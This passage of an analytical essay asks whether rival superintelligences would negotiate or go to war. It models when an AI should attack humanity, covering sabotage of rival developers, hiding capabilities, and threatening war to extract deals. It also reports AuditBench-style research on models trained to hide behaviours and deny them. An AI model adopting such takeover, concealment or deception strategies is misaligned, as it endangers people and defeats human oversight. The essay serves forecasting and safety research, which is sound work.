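The battle-royale argument also includes a simple model of when an AI should attack. Let *P* be the chance that its plan for defeating humanity would succeed if it attacked now. *P* rises over time as the AI learns and gathers resources. Let *N* be the effective number of AIs in the contest, including this one, adjusted for the strength of the others. If each has an equal chance in the final war, the AI's overall chance of winning is

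*P* / *N*.

Waiting raises *P*, but it also gives people time to build more rivals.

Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while *N* starts at 1 and grows by half every year. The middle column of the table gives the AI's overall chance of success, and the right-hand column gives it with the growth rates swapped.

| Year of attack | Fast-growing AI | Slow-growing AI |
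|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The fast-growing AI should wait. Its chances peak at about 6.8% after six and a half years, when *P* reaches 100%, and then fall because each new rival lowers them. The slow-growing AI has its best chance on the first day, so it attacks at once, whether that chance is 10% or 0.001%.

The weaker system attacks sooner because it expects a stronger one to destroy it later. If most early systems were like this, there would be a steady stream of doomed attacks. The model's author expects takeover to be very hard and early systems to be rather stupid, and so finds this result fairly reassuring, because the failed attacks would give people plenty of warning.

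In the model, quick plans also do better than thorough ones. If the fast-growing AI had a plan that would be ready in three years but had at most a 50% chance of working, its overall chance of success would be about 15%, more than double its chance if it waited for certainty.

An AI could also try to slow the arrival of new rivals by sabotaging other developers or by frightening people into building fewer AIs. In one version of the model, an AI does this in year three, which halves its chance of success. The number of rivals then grows by only 20% a year, and the AI's chance eventually reaches 2%, double what it started with. If the same plan takes six years, there are already too many rivals for it to help.

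Several AIs might pool their knowledge and destroy any that refused to join. Or the others might all turn on whichever AI was closest to winning, and even help humans defeat it. If that kept happening, the result would look more like a standoff than a fight that one AI wins, and people might survive by playing the AIs off against each other.

The model leaves out settlements because it assigns value only to total victory. A system with a 1% chance of taking everything should accept any reliable offer of more than 1%, unless it likes to gamble. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They use the threat of war to demand a deal and end up with three-quarters of space between them, while Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter and the freedom to act as it likes on Earth. The scenario is fiction, and its author considers war plausible too,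 but chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model.

A very weak AI would have much less to bargain with. Threatening an attack that will almost certainly fail gives it little leverage, unless the failed attack would do a lot of damage. An AI that expects its developers to switch it off next week may also have no chance to receive its share of a deal. The early-attack result is therefore most convincing for weak systems that nobody has a reason to make a deal with, and less relevant to a contest between superintelligences of similar power.

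### A cheap war for a whole galaxy

Another participant in the exchange between Drexler and Yudkowsky gave a different reason to expect war. Nearly any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more power, so two systems with unrelated long-term goals will both seek control of the same galaxy. They may cooperate for a while, but the balance of power will eventually tip, and the stronger will then remove the weaker with little loss to itself. If an alliance of AIs defeated humanity, its members would then fight each other until only one was left. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts this kind of outcome, in which a single AI controls everything, with futures in which several AIs reach a fairly stable balance.

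The argument that rivals would avoid war because it wastes resources seems weak here. The war would take place early, on or near Earth, and would decide who gets the whole galaxy. Whatever the two sides used up or destroyed would be trivial compared with what the winner gained.

In the bargaining model, the less of the prize a war would destroy, the less room there is for a deal. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a deal remains possible until the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 125%. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if the prize is the galaxy, a war that used up everything in our solar system would destroy roughly one part in 100 billion of it. The bargaining range between two systems whose goals don't overlap would be equally narrow, and a deal would become impossible once their estimates added up to slightly more than 100%.

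Peace is fragile when each side would lose little by fighting, but that isn't a reason to fight. The participant who made the argument went further and called the contest strictly zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one system is an equal loss for the other. Others in the discussion pointed out that this is wrong for systems with unrelated goals. In a zero-sum contest, each side would be indifferent between mutual destruction and a coin toss for the universe. A paperclip maximiser facing a pencil maximiser would much prefer the coin toss, because a universe full of pencils is no worse for it than an empty one.

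The reply was that mutual destruction is too unlikely to matter. On this view, wars have winners, and the nuclear balance, where both sides would lose, is a temporary result of current technology. That may be right, but it is a guess about weapons that don't exist yet, and nobody in the discussion had much evidence for it.

Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for the argument. As the earlier square-root example showed, they leave room for a deal even if war does no damage. If two such systems are evenly matched, each values a guaranteed half of the galaxy at √0.5, or about 0.71, and a coin flip for all or nothing at only 0.50, so each would accept any share above a quarter. The main danger for them is ending up with nothing, and the resources a war would destroy are a minor concern.

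A system with linear returns values the last star as much as the first, so it has no such reason for caution. It would value a guaranteed half of the galaxy the same as an even chance of winning all of it in a war that destroyed nothing. Two of these systems could get the same gamble from a lottery without fighting, but they would need some way to make the loser hand over the galaxy. Since they would gain so little by avoiding war, even a small doubt that the loser would comply could be enough to make one of them attack.

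In *AI Prospects*, Drexler argues that greatly expanded resources can reduce the incentive for conflict even when dividing them is a zero-sum game. Whether this is true depends on how quickly returns diminish. With linear returns, a bigger prize doesn't make a system more cautious. The same is true with square-root utility, where a system would give up a guaranteed half only for a better than 71% chance of everything, however big the prize is. Size matters if returns diminish faster, for example if utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of units a system controls. The system would then gamble on a chance above about 58% if there were 1 unit to divide, but would need a chance of about 95% if there were a million.

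Humans value most things less the more they have, but AI systems might not. The AI Futures Project scenario assumes that Agent-4 and Deep-2 care more about scale than people do, enough to risk annihilation for the chance to control whole galaxies. Elara-3 is as cautious as the humans it represents and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, so it accepts a quarter of space even though its side would probably win. In this scenario, the AIs that are more willing to fight get a better deal without fighting.

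### Spite, grudges and a taste for risk

Some agents might fight because they don't see a war as much of a loss. Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for traits that shrink the set of deals an agent prefers to fighting. A purely spiteful agent wants to minimise whatever its rival values. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. If two unforgiving agents prefer different settlements, they act as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit to anything.

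Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely but milder versions still matter. A slightly spiteful agent gets some satisfaction from the damage a war does to its rival, which offsets part of its own losses. In the earlier table, a goal overlap of −0.5 cut the bargaining range from 10% of the prize to about 3%. That leaves little room for bluffing or mistakes about the odds.

A slight taste for risk also narrows the range of splits that both systems would accept. If the two systems in that table have no overlap, and their utility is their share raised to the power of 1.1, the 10% range shrinks to about 4%. At a power of 1.2, no acceptable split remains, because each system would need more than half to give up its chance of winning everything.

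Developers might build an AI like this by accident, by training systems to beat each other. For example, suppose an agent can either build something that adds 5 points to its own score, or sabotage its opponent, which adds only 2 points to its own score but takes 6 from the opponent's. An agent rewarded for its own score would learn to build, but one rewarded for its lead over the opponent would learn to sabotage, because sabotage improves its lead by 8 points and building by only 5. Clifton compares this to models in evolutionary biology in which natural selection can favour spite, as well as aggression towards outsiders.

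The effect should be weaker in large groups. In a contest between two agents, hurting your rival is as good as helping yourself, but among a hundred, it improves your position against only one of them, and the other 98 benefit from the damage without contributing. Large contests can still encourage risk-taking if only the very best performers survive, because a strategy with a poor average score and a few spectacular results will often produce the winner.

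Clifton suggests that an AI that learns its preferences from human behaviour might inherit biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. For instance, it might treat every negotiation as a contest with one winner.

Hostility learned in training may not last. An agent that learns to sabotage opponents may do it only to score points, and stop when it no longer helps. Developers can also train agents to be less hostile. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests changing training data and methods to reduce vengefulness and zero-sum thinking. It also cites experiments in which AI agents cooperated better when researchers made them care more about future rewards or dislike unequal outcomes. Those agents were far simpler than a superintelligence, but the experiments show that training can encourage cooperation as well as conflict.

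These traits would matter most if both rivals had them. A mildly risk-loving system can usually still make a deal with a cautious one, since the cautious one will accept a smaller share. Two systems from the same kind of competitive training would have more trouble reaching a deal.

### When the part that chooses war doesn't pay for it

If a superintelligence is an organisation of different AIs, as Goldstein thinks possible, it may not be the single decision-maker that Fearon assumes. One part could then gain from a war that harmed the rest.

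In the example from the start, a deal gives A 60 units of the prize and war is worth 50. Suppose A's weapons branch controls 10% of A's resources in peacetime but would control 30% after a war. The branch gets 6 units from the deal and can expect 15 from fighting. If the weapons branch makes the decision, A goes to war, even though A as a whole can expect 10 units less than the deal would give it.

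One reply is that a superintelligence would foresee this and organise itself better. The rest of A has 54 units in peace and only 35 after a war, so it would give the weapons branch up to 19 units to keep the peace, and the branch would accept anything over 9. This is the original bargaining problem inside a single system. The parts of one system may be able to check on each other more easily than two rivals could, and a central controller could force them to keep their promises. But if the weapons branch can exaggerate the threat from outside, or if nobody can stop it from starting a war on its own, the internal deal can fail for the same reasons deals between states fail.

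A swarm of identical copies would fit Fearon's assumption better. If all the copies want the same number of paperclips in the universe, no matter who makes them, they don't care which copy loses its hardware in a war. But if each copy wants to make the paperclips itself, the copies are rivals too. Their goals can also diverge if developers update some copies before others, which brings back the problem of the red and blue paperclips.

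### Hiding from rivals

A system that fears attack could also avoid both war and negotiation by hiding. Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* takes the idea from the *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations stay silent so that more advanced ones won't find and destroy them. The post suggests that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might limit the resources it gathers, taking enough to keep working on its goal but not enough to attract attention. According to the post, this is somewhat reassuring, since an AI that fears other AIs has a reason not to take over the world.

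Hiding would suit a system with modest goals. If a paperclip maximiser with linear returns hides by limiting itself to 1% of the available resources, it gives up 99% of the paperclips it could make. It would do better to fight if its chance of total victory were above 1%, or to accept almost any reliable deal. Such a system would probably hide only until it was strong enough to do something else.

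The post also compares the situation to mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. But a system that hides can't deter a rival or make a deal with it, because the rival doesn't know the system exists, so hiding keeps the system safe only until it is found.

Secrecy is useful to an attacker too. In one online account of how an AI might attack another, the attacker conceals its existence while it maps the target's hardware and backups, then destroys them all in a single strike. A system that discovers a hidden rival may be unable to tell whether the rival is hiding out of fear or preparing to attack.

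Early superintelligences would also have trouble hiding their existence, because they would run in large datacentres whose owners would know they were there. They could more easily hide what they can do or what they want. In the AI Futures Project scenario, everyone knows that Agent-4 exists, but for weeks the American government does not know that China has a copy of Agent-4 or that Agent-4 is working with Deep-2.

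## The case that their goals cannot be known well enough to predict

Predictions of a deal and of a war both rest on made-up goals. A paperclip maximiser that values every extra paperclip equally might gamble on a war that a system that values each further gain less would avoid, and a slightly spiteful system might fight where an indifferent one would settle. Nobody knows which of these, if any, a real superintelligence would resemble. Some people conclude that nobody can forecast whether rival systems would negotiate or fight.

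A forecaster might not know the systems' goals, or might know the goals but not what the systems would do to achieve them. For example, someone playing against a chess program knows it is designed to win but often can't predict its next move.

### Training selects behaviour

Developers of a modern AI system write a learning algorithm, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on whatever the developers measure. They don't write in a goal, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, describes such systems as "grown" and compares the process to natural selection. Selection favoured genes that left more descendants, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk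 food.

Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded would have had little chance of predicting that humans would enjoy slapstick comedy or prefer frozen ice cream to melted. MIRI thinks that if AI training is anything like this, trying to name a superintelligence's final objective in advance "seems hopeless". In *Why would an AI steer toward anything*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect odd behaviour that is rare today to become more prominent as AIs take on new kinds of work.

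The part of a goal that matters for war could be completely invisible in training. Suppose developers train two systems, L and C, on tasks with at most 100 units of hardware at stake. L's utility is the number of units it controls, *x*. C's utility is

1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/1,000,000</sup>,

which rises in almost a straight line at first and levels off after a few million units. L would swap an even chance of 100 units for any guaranteed amount above 50, and C would swap it for any amount above 49.999. No realistic test on that scale would tell them apart. With 10 million units at stake, L would give up a guaranteed half for any chance of everything above 50%, while C would hold out for a chance above 99%. The same training record is compatible with a system that needs little encouragement to fight and one that would almost never risk it.

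In an early comment on whether anyone could predict a world run by superintelligences, Bostrom wrote that one could argue for looking at the values of the people who will build them. This would work if the builders could reliably pass on their values, but MIRI denies that they can.

### Reading the aims of present models

Researchers have a rough measure of how well they can discover what a model has learned to do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

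The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Success averaged only 22.2% across the tools on the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been penalised in training for confessing.

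Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best questioning tools. One of them, which pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Models steered this way often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them. Clear evidence didn't always help either. One hidden behaviour was to become much more peppy as a conversation went on, and the investigator read summaries that described this directly but took it for ordinary flattery.

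These figures may be too pessimistic, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might get more out of the same tools. They may also be too optimistic, because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour deliberately in a narrow round of training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually. The researchers also knew the right answers and could mark the guesses, but nobody will be able to check guesses about a superintelligence's goals that way. Finally, most of the hidden behaviours were habits, such as flattering people, which are little help in predicting what a system would risk for something as large as a galaxy.

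*Spilling the Beans* (2025) distinguishes between detecting that a model has a hidden objective and identifying what that objective is. Simple detectors that read a model's internal activity can be used to test for a hidden objective, but not to identify it. The paper's method trains the model to report what the objective is. A rival deciding what to offer needs this information, because it already assumes that the other side has goals but doesn't know what they are.

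Copies of a model may disclose hidden behaviour more often than the original. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained copies on the outputs of some AuditBench models. At their most revealing, the copies disclosed the hidden behaviour in an average of 65% of answers under the most direct prompt, compared with about 22% for the originals. But no existing test model reliably uses strategy to evade audits, so researchers haven't been able to try the method on the systems that would worry them most.

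Researchers have had better results reading what a model is about to do next. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model working through lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They read the outputs of 122 of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. At the end of the previous line of code, the description they obtained from these outputs at least partly matched the next task about 60% of the time. This rose to over 90% a moment later, still before the model began the task. When the researchers inserted the same signal into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation there.

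This is impressive, but the model's overall goal was already known, because it was in the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model keeps going back to its instructions to work out what remains to be done, instead of carrying the goal forward internally. If much stronger systems worked this way too, predicting their aims would require knowing what text they would be reading at the time.

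Researchers haven't even settled how useful it is to describe language models as having beliefs and desires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) summarises one philosophical view, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it, and assuming it is rational, predicts its actions well enough. According to the paper, the field has no systematic way to test how well such predictions work for language models. The paper proposes a test for decisions that depend on a single unknown yes-or-no fact, which are far simpler than deciding how to divide the world with a rival.

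### Systems that rewrite their own goals

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could read a system's utility function exactly, the reading might soon be out of date. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a system might rewrite its own goals to get better treatment from others.

A system usually has a strong reason to keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser would normally reject a switch to thumbtacks because switching would result in fewer paperclips. The exception is when other agents can see at least part of the system's utility function and act differently because of it. For example, two agents might have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one visibly rewrites itself so that any share below $80 would be terrible for it, the other does best to accept $20. The first agent is then $30 better off, by its old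 utility function, than it would have been with an even split.

Acting tough wouldn't get the agent the same result, because an agent that still prefers $50 to nothing will give in if the other side holds firm, and the other side knows it. The rewrite works because it removes the reason to give in. But if both agents do it, their demands add up to $160 and they both get nothing.

A system could use the same trick to make its threats or promises believable, by giving itself a desire for revenge or a strong dislike of breaking its word. It might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, to deter blackmailers. Miller and colleagues note that this aversion would be hard to specify, because the system would still need to pay a barista who refuses to hand over a coffee for free.

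In one example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies rewrites itself to hate green paperclips and makes sure everyone can tell. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of producing more paperclips. An observer who met the system after the change could correctly identify its current goals but wouldn't know why it had them.

Goals could also drift through a series of alliances. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to rewrite themselves so that both value the two products equally. Their goals, which had no overlap, are now identical, so they have nothing left to fight about. Then they meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new utility functions, the extra thumbtacks they could make together outweigh all the lost paperclips,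 so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has now chosen, in two voluntary steps, to oppose paperclips. If it had met the third system first, it would have had no reason to accept those terms.

To prevent this, the first rewrite could include a rule against any later change that conflicts with the original goal. The allies would also worry that another rewrite might erase any concern for thumbtacks that the first one added.

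The best utility function may also depend on what everyone else has chosen. Miller and colleagues imagine a population of aggressive and passive systems that meet in pairs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two passive systems split 10 units evenly, an aggressive one takes all 10 from a passive one, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 5 each. The population is stable when half the systems are aggressive, because both types then average 2.5 units per meeting. A quarter of meetings end in a fight. If each side loses only 2 units in a fight, the stable share of aggressive systems rises to about 71%, and about half of all meetings end in a fight. A forecaster with these numbers could predict how common fights would be without knowing which type any given system would become. That forecast would be much less useful in a world with two superintelligences than in one with thousands.

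The argument has limits. A system that is far stronger than everyone else doesn't care how others treat it, so it has no reason to change its goals. Miller and colleagues also point out that an observer could at least partly predict these changes, because they are meant to influence other agents. The argument also requires a system that can rewrite its goals precisely and convince others that it has done so. A superintelligence would have to be much better at this than today's developers, who, according to MIRI, have no method for putting a particular goal into a system or checking that it is there.

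### Predicting a better player

Even if the superintelligences' goals were fixed and fully known, we would still have to predict their strategies. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his editor's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

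Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves to build something that played better than they did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to agents that build other agents. If two rivals designed a joint successor smarter than themselves, they too would have to approve it without knowing exactly what it would do.

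In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could do so could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof shows less than it seems to, because someone can predict some of a system's decisions without matching its intelligence. A child who has learned noughts and crosses can predict that a superintelligence won't lose at it, and Arbital accepts that superhuman play is impossible in a game so simple that people already know the best moves. Yampolskiy rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and he allows that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

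He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science implying that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But people can still prove things about particular programs. He mentions other research in which processes that no shortcut could predict in detail became predictable at a coarser level. Whether two systems go to war is a fairly coarse question, closer to asking who will win a chess game than what the twentieth move will be.

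Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument for coarse prediction in *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences. He can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster without being able to predict Kasparov's moves. Similarly, a visitor in a strange city can be confident that a friend will reach the airport without being able to predict which way the friend will turn at each junction.

This works because Yudkowsky knows what Kasparov and the friend want, Kasparov is the stronger player, and nobody is trying to drive the friend somewhere else. A capable system can't be counted on to get what it wants when an equally capable one wants the same hardware. If Kasparov played an equal, an observer who knew that both wanted to win still couldn't predict who would win or whether they would agree to a draw. Chess is also a poor model for bargaining because the two players can't both come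 out ahead.

The chess comparison does help with interpreting surprises. A strange move from a player that moves at random should make its opponent expect to win sooner, but Arbital argues that a strange move from Deep Blue should make the opponent expect to do worse, because the program has probably found something better than the moves a human would consider. Similarly, if a superintelligence rejected a seemingly generous offer, an observer should hesitate to call that a blunder, because the superintelligence might know something about the coming war, or about a better deal, that the observer doesn't.

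### Different goals, the same needs

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, we can't infer what a system wants from how intelligent it is. His work also includes a partial answer to this problem, instrumental convergence, which Miller and colleagues trace to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A system with almost any final goal is more likely to achieve it if it survives, improves itself and acquires resources, so it will probably try to do all three. Similarly, a stranger probably wants health and money, even if we don't know the stranger's ambitions.

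Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could work out that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. People may therefore be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. MIRI reasons this way when it predicts that a superintelligence would want more resources and control. In the comment mentioned earlier, Bostrom thought that if several agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

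This is a good basis for predicting what rival systems would compete over, but a poor one for predicting whether they would negotiate or fight, because the arguments for both outcomes start from the same desire for resources. MIRI expects a superintelligence to eliminate all its rivals for good if it has an easy way to do so, but it wouldn't have an easy way to eliminate a rival of similar strength.

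### Descendants of today's models

Some people object that the argument from ignorance treats superintelligences as if they could be any possible mind. They will more likely be descendants of today's language models, and developers know a lot about how those models learn. The training that teaches a model to negotiate will affect how it bargains later. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training data, so a bizarre, complicated goal is less likely than a simple one. When today's models learn to cheat in training, the result often looks like an exaggerated human trait, such as extreme agreeableness, or a crude shortcut, such as searching for the file that grades their work.

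One critic of idealised accounts of superintelligence expects such systems to be about as flawed as the US defence and intelligence agencies, though in different ways. Those flaws would make them easier to imagine but no more peaceful, because a system could misjudge its opponent or mishandle its weapons, and its opponent could misread its actions.

But human-like failures may just be the easiest kind to notice, and a simple pattern can still be one that nobody intended, as with the taste for sugar. MIRI adds that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, because having a real chance of taking over puts it in a fundamentally different situation. Knowledge of training methods is probably most useful for predicting the first superintelligences, and less useful for later ones that have redesigned themselves several times. The public may also have the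 least access to this knowledge when it matters most, since developers can keep their methods secret.

### What survives ignorance of the goals

In one online exchange about two superintelligences, a sceptic argued that the contest would be so complex that it was almost impossible to predict. The other participant agreed that people know almost nothing about how AIs would bargain, but still expected a bargain because both sides would prefer it to war. Much of this disagreement comes from conflating several claims. The two sides may fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war, or they may reach one on terms that nobody foresaw or with some parties left out.

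Whether a deal exists hardly depends on the systems' goals. In the earlier overlap calculation, the bargaining range disappeared only when the goals were directly opposed. Two systems are unlikely to end up with such goals by chance, though hostile governments could train their systems to ruin each other.

A strong enough taste for risk can eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. So can a goal that two systems can't share, such as being the only superintelligence left. A forecaster who knows nothing about the goals can't rule these out. It is therefore reasonable to think that a deal better than war would probably exist, but not to call it certain.

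The terms of a deal are much harder to predict, and they get harder to predict the more a war would destroy. For two evenly matched systems with no overlap in their goals, the range of acceptable splits was 45% to 55% when war destroyed a tenth of the prize, but it would be 5% to 95% if war destroyed nine-tenths. If a war would be devastating, both sides would almost certainly prefer some deal, but one of them might accept almost nothing.

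Whether rival superintelligences reach a deal depends on facts that their goals don't determine. Two systems might fight because both overrate their chances of winning, as in the earlier example of mutual optimism, but the same systems with the same goals might settle if they could show each other the true odds. A forecaster would need to know how well the systems could check each other's strength and hold each other to a promise. Even then, if Gartzke is right about wars between states, part of the outcome would be close to random.

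With three or more systems, it also becomes unclear who would be included in a deal. Suppose three equally strong systems each hold a third of the world's resources, and any two can be sure of defeating the third in a fight that destroys a tenth of all resources. If A and B defeat C, they can take 45% each. C can try to save itself by offering A 50% to attack B instead, which would leave 40% for C. B can then make a better offer to one of the others, and so on. For no pair to gain by attacking, every pair would need to hold at least 90% between them. That would take 135% of the resources, so some pair can always gain by attacking, however the resources are divided.

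This calculation requires only that the systems' goals don't overlap, whatever they want the resources for. Knowing the goals would help with prediction if two of the three systems valued much the same things, because those two would be natural allies and the third would be in the most danger.

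## Could they learn each other's strength and aims?

Like anyone forecasting whether they would negotiate or fight, rival superintelligences would each have to work out how well the other can fight and what it wants. Each would also know that the other could gain by misleading it.

### A sensible gamble

Private information can cause a war even if neither side makes a mistake. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 and fighting again costs each side 10, but B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. B knows which, but A knows only that B is strong with probability *q*. A makes a single offer, and if B rejects it, they fight.

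War is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one. If A offers 60, either kind of B accepts, and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80. But a strong B fights, and that war is worth only 20 to A. Offers in between are pointless, because they give a weak B more than it needs to accept and still don't satisfy a strong one.

On average, the low offer gives A

80(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 80 − 60*q*,

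which is more than the safe 40 whenever *q* is below two-thirds. If *q* is 0.25, A expects 65 from the low offer, so it gambles, and war follows a quarter of the time. Each of those wars destroys 20 units that a deal would have saved.

The lecture outline *The Causes of War* calls this a risk-return trade-off and distinguishes such risks from mistakes. Better reasoning wouldn't help A, because A lacks a fact about B. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likewise says about AI in general that these failures come from strategic incentives, not a lack of ability, so more capable systems may not avoid them by default.

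DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, analyse a version of this game. Write *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> for a strong and a weak B's chances of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> for the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize. A gambles if

*q* < (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) / (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>).

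In the example this is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. A is more willing to gamble when war would do less damage. If each side lost only 1 by fighting, A would gamble unless it was more than 95% sure that B was strong.

Hidden aims can have the same effect as hidden weapons. Fearon points out that war can break out even if both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose both know that B has a 50% chance of winning, but A doesn't know how much B minds the damage. War is worth 40 to B if the damage costs it 10, but only 10 if the damage costs it 40. A's own cost is still 10. A can offer 40 and keep 60, or offer 10 and end up with either 90 or a war worth 40. A will risk the lower offer whenever the chance that war costs B only 10 is below 60%.

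### Why not simply ask?

A could ask B how strong it is, but a weak B gets 60 if A believes it is strong and 20 if A knows the truth, so B would claim to be strong whether or not it was. In Fearon's model, if making an announcement does not itself reduce B's payoff, A makes the same demand whatever B says, except in cases where A chooses its demands at random.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings had little effect on Germany's leaders. Russia had reason to give the same warning whether or not it meant to fight.

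A signal is more convincing if a weak party would lose more by copying it than it would gain. In the first example, a weak B gains 40 by passing for a strong one, so a convincing signal would have to set a weak B back by more than 40. States build weapons or mobilise troops to send such signals, but Fearon notes that these actions can raise the risk of war.

Better negotiating rules don't solve the problem either. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) shows that, within a broad class of procedures, any procedure that always keeps the peace must give a party the same payoff whatever its private information. Otherwise, the party would claim to be whichever type did best. A strong B won't accept less than 60, so a weak B must also get at least 60, which leaves A with at most 40. If *q* is 0.25, A expects 50 from going to war with a B of unknown strength. A would therefore reject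 any procedure that guaranteed peace, unless B could prove its strength.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result about trade in 1983. In their theorem, a seller has one indivisible item and there is one buyer. Each privately knows how much they value the item, and the two values are independent. Each value could lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a sale could benefit both sides. Both care only about their average gain, either can walk away, and no outsider subsidises the deal. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

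The theorem holds because each side gains by misstating its value a little, so some worthwhile sales fall through. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, even the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's.

The theorem isn't about war, and it assumes that neither side can prove what it knows. Two AI systems might be able to.

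### When silence gives a rival away

Suppose B can prove its strength but can't fake the proof, and the two sides will divide the prize according to A's best estimate of the odds. B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. If A assumes a silent B has the average chance, 50%, then a B with a 60% or 70% chance will prove it to get a larger share. The average among the silent types is now 40%, so a B with a 50% chance does better by proving it too. That lowers the average to 35%, so a B with a 40% chance also proves it. Only a B with a 30% chance stays silent, so A can infer B's strength even when B proves nothing.

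Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the result in 1981, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that all the evidence comes out if a party can prove any true claim. Nobody has to force the weaker types to disclose anything. If superintelligences could prove claims about themselves this easily, one that refused an inspection would only look weaker to its rival.

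But A must also know that B could have proved its strength. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* notes that unraveling fails if A is unsure how much evidence B has and B can't prove that it has shown all of it. A system might stay silent only because it doesn't fully understand its own workings, and a weak system could falsely give the same reason.

Unraveling can still happen when disclosure has a cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure by company managers is still possible if the cost never exceeds what a manager gains by not being mistaken for one with the worst possible news. By the same reasoning, a B with a 40% chance of winning would pay 5 for an inspection to avoid being mistaken for one with a 30% chance, but not 15.

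The classical result of full disclosure also fails if some types of party can't produce evidence that distinguishes them from the rest. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) finds conditions under which a party still discloses everything, but only when it chose what to learn rather than starting out with the information.

B also needs to gain something by proving its strength. In the original example, A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a strong B that proves itself gets 60, the same as it already expects from war. Even a tiny inspection fee would keep it silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which the other side uses whatever it learns to push the discloser down to the least it will accept. In some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence ends up worse off than if it could disclose nothing.

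### Disclosure with conditions

A strong B has a better reason to stay silent if proving its strength would expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton give their second country a weak point that could be in either of two places. Suppose that if A attacked the right place, A would gain 5 and B would lose 15, but if A attacked the wrong one, A would lose more than 5. A won't attack on a guess, but inspectors who come to measure B's strength will also find the weak point. A would then offer 60 and attack anyway, leaving a strong B with 45, so B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

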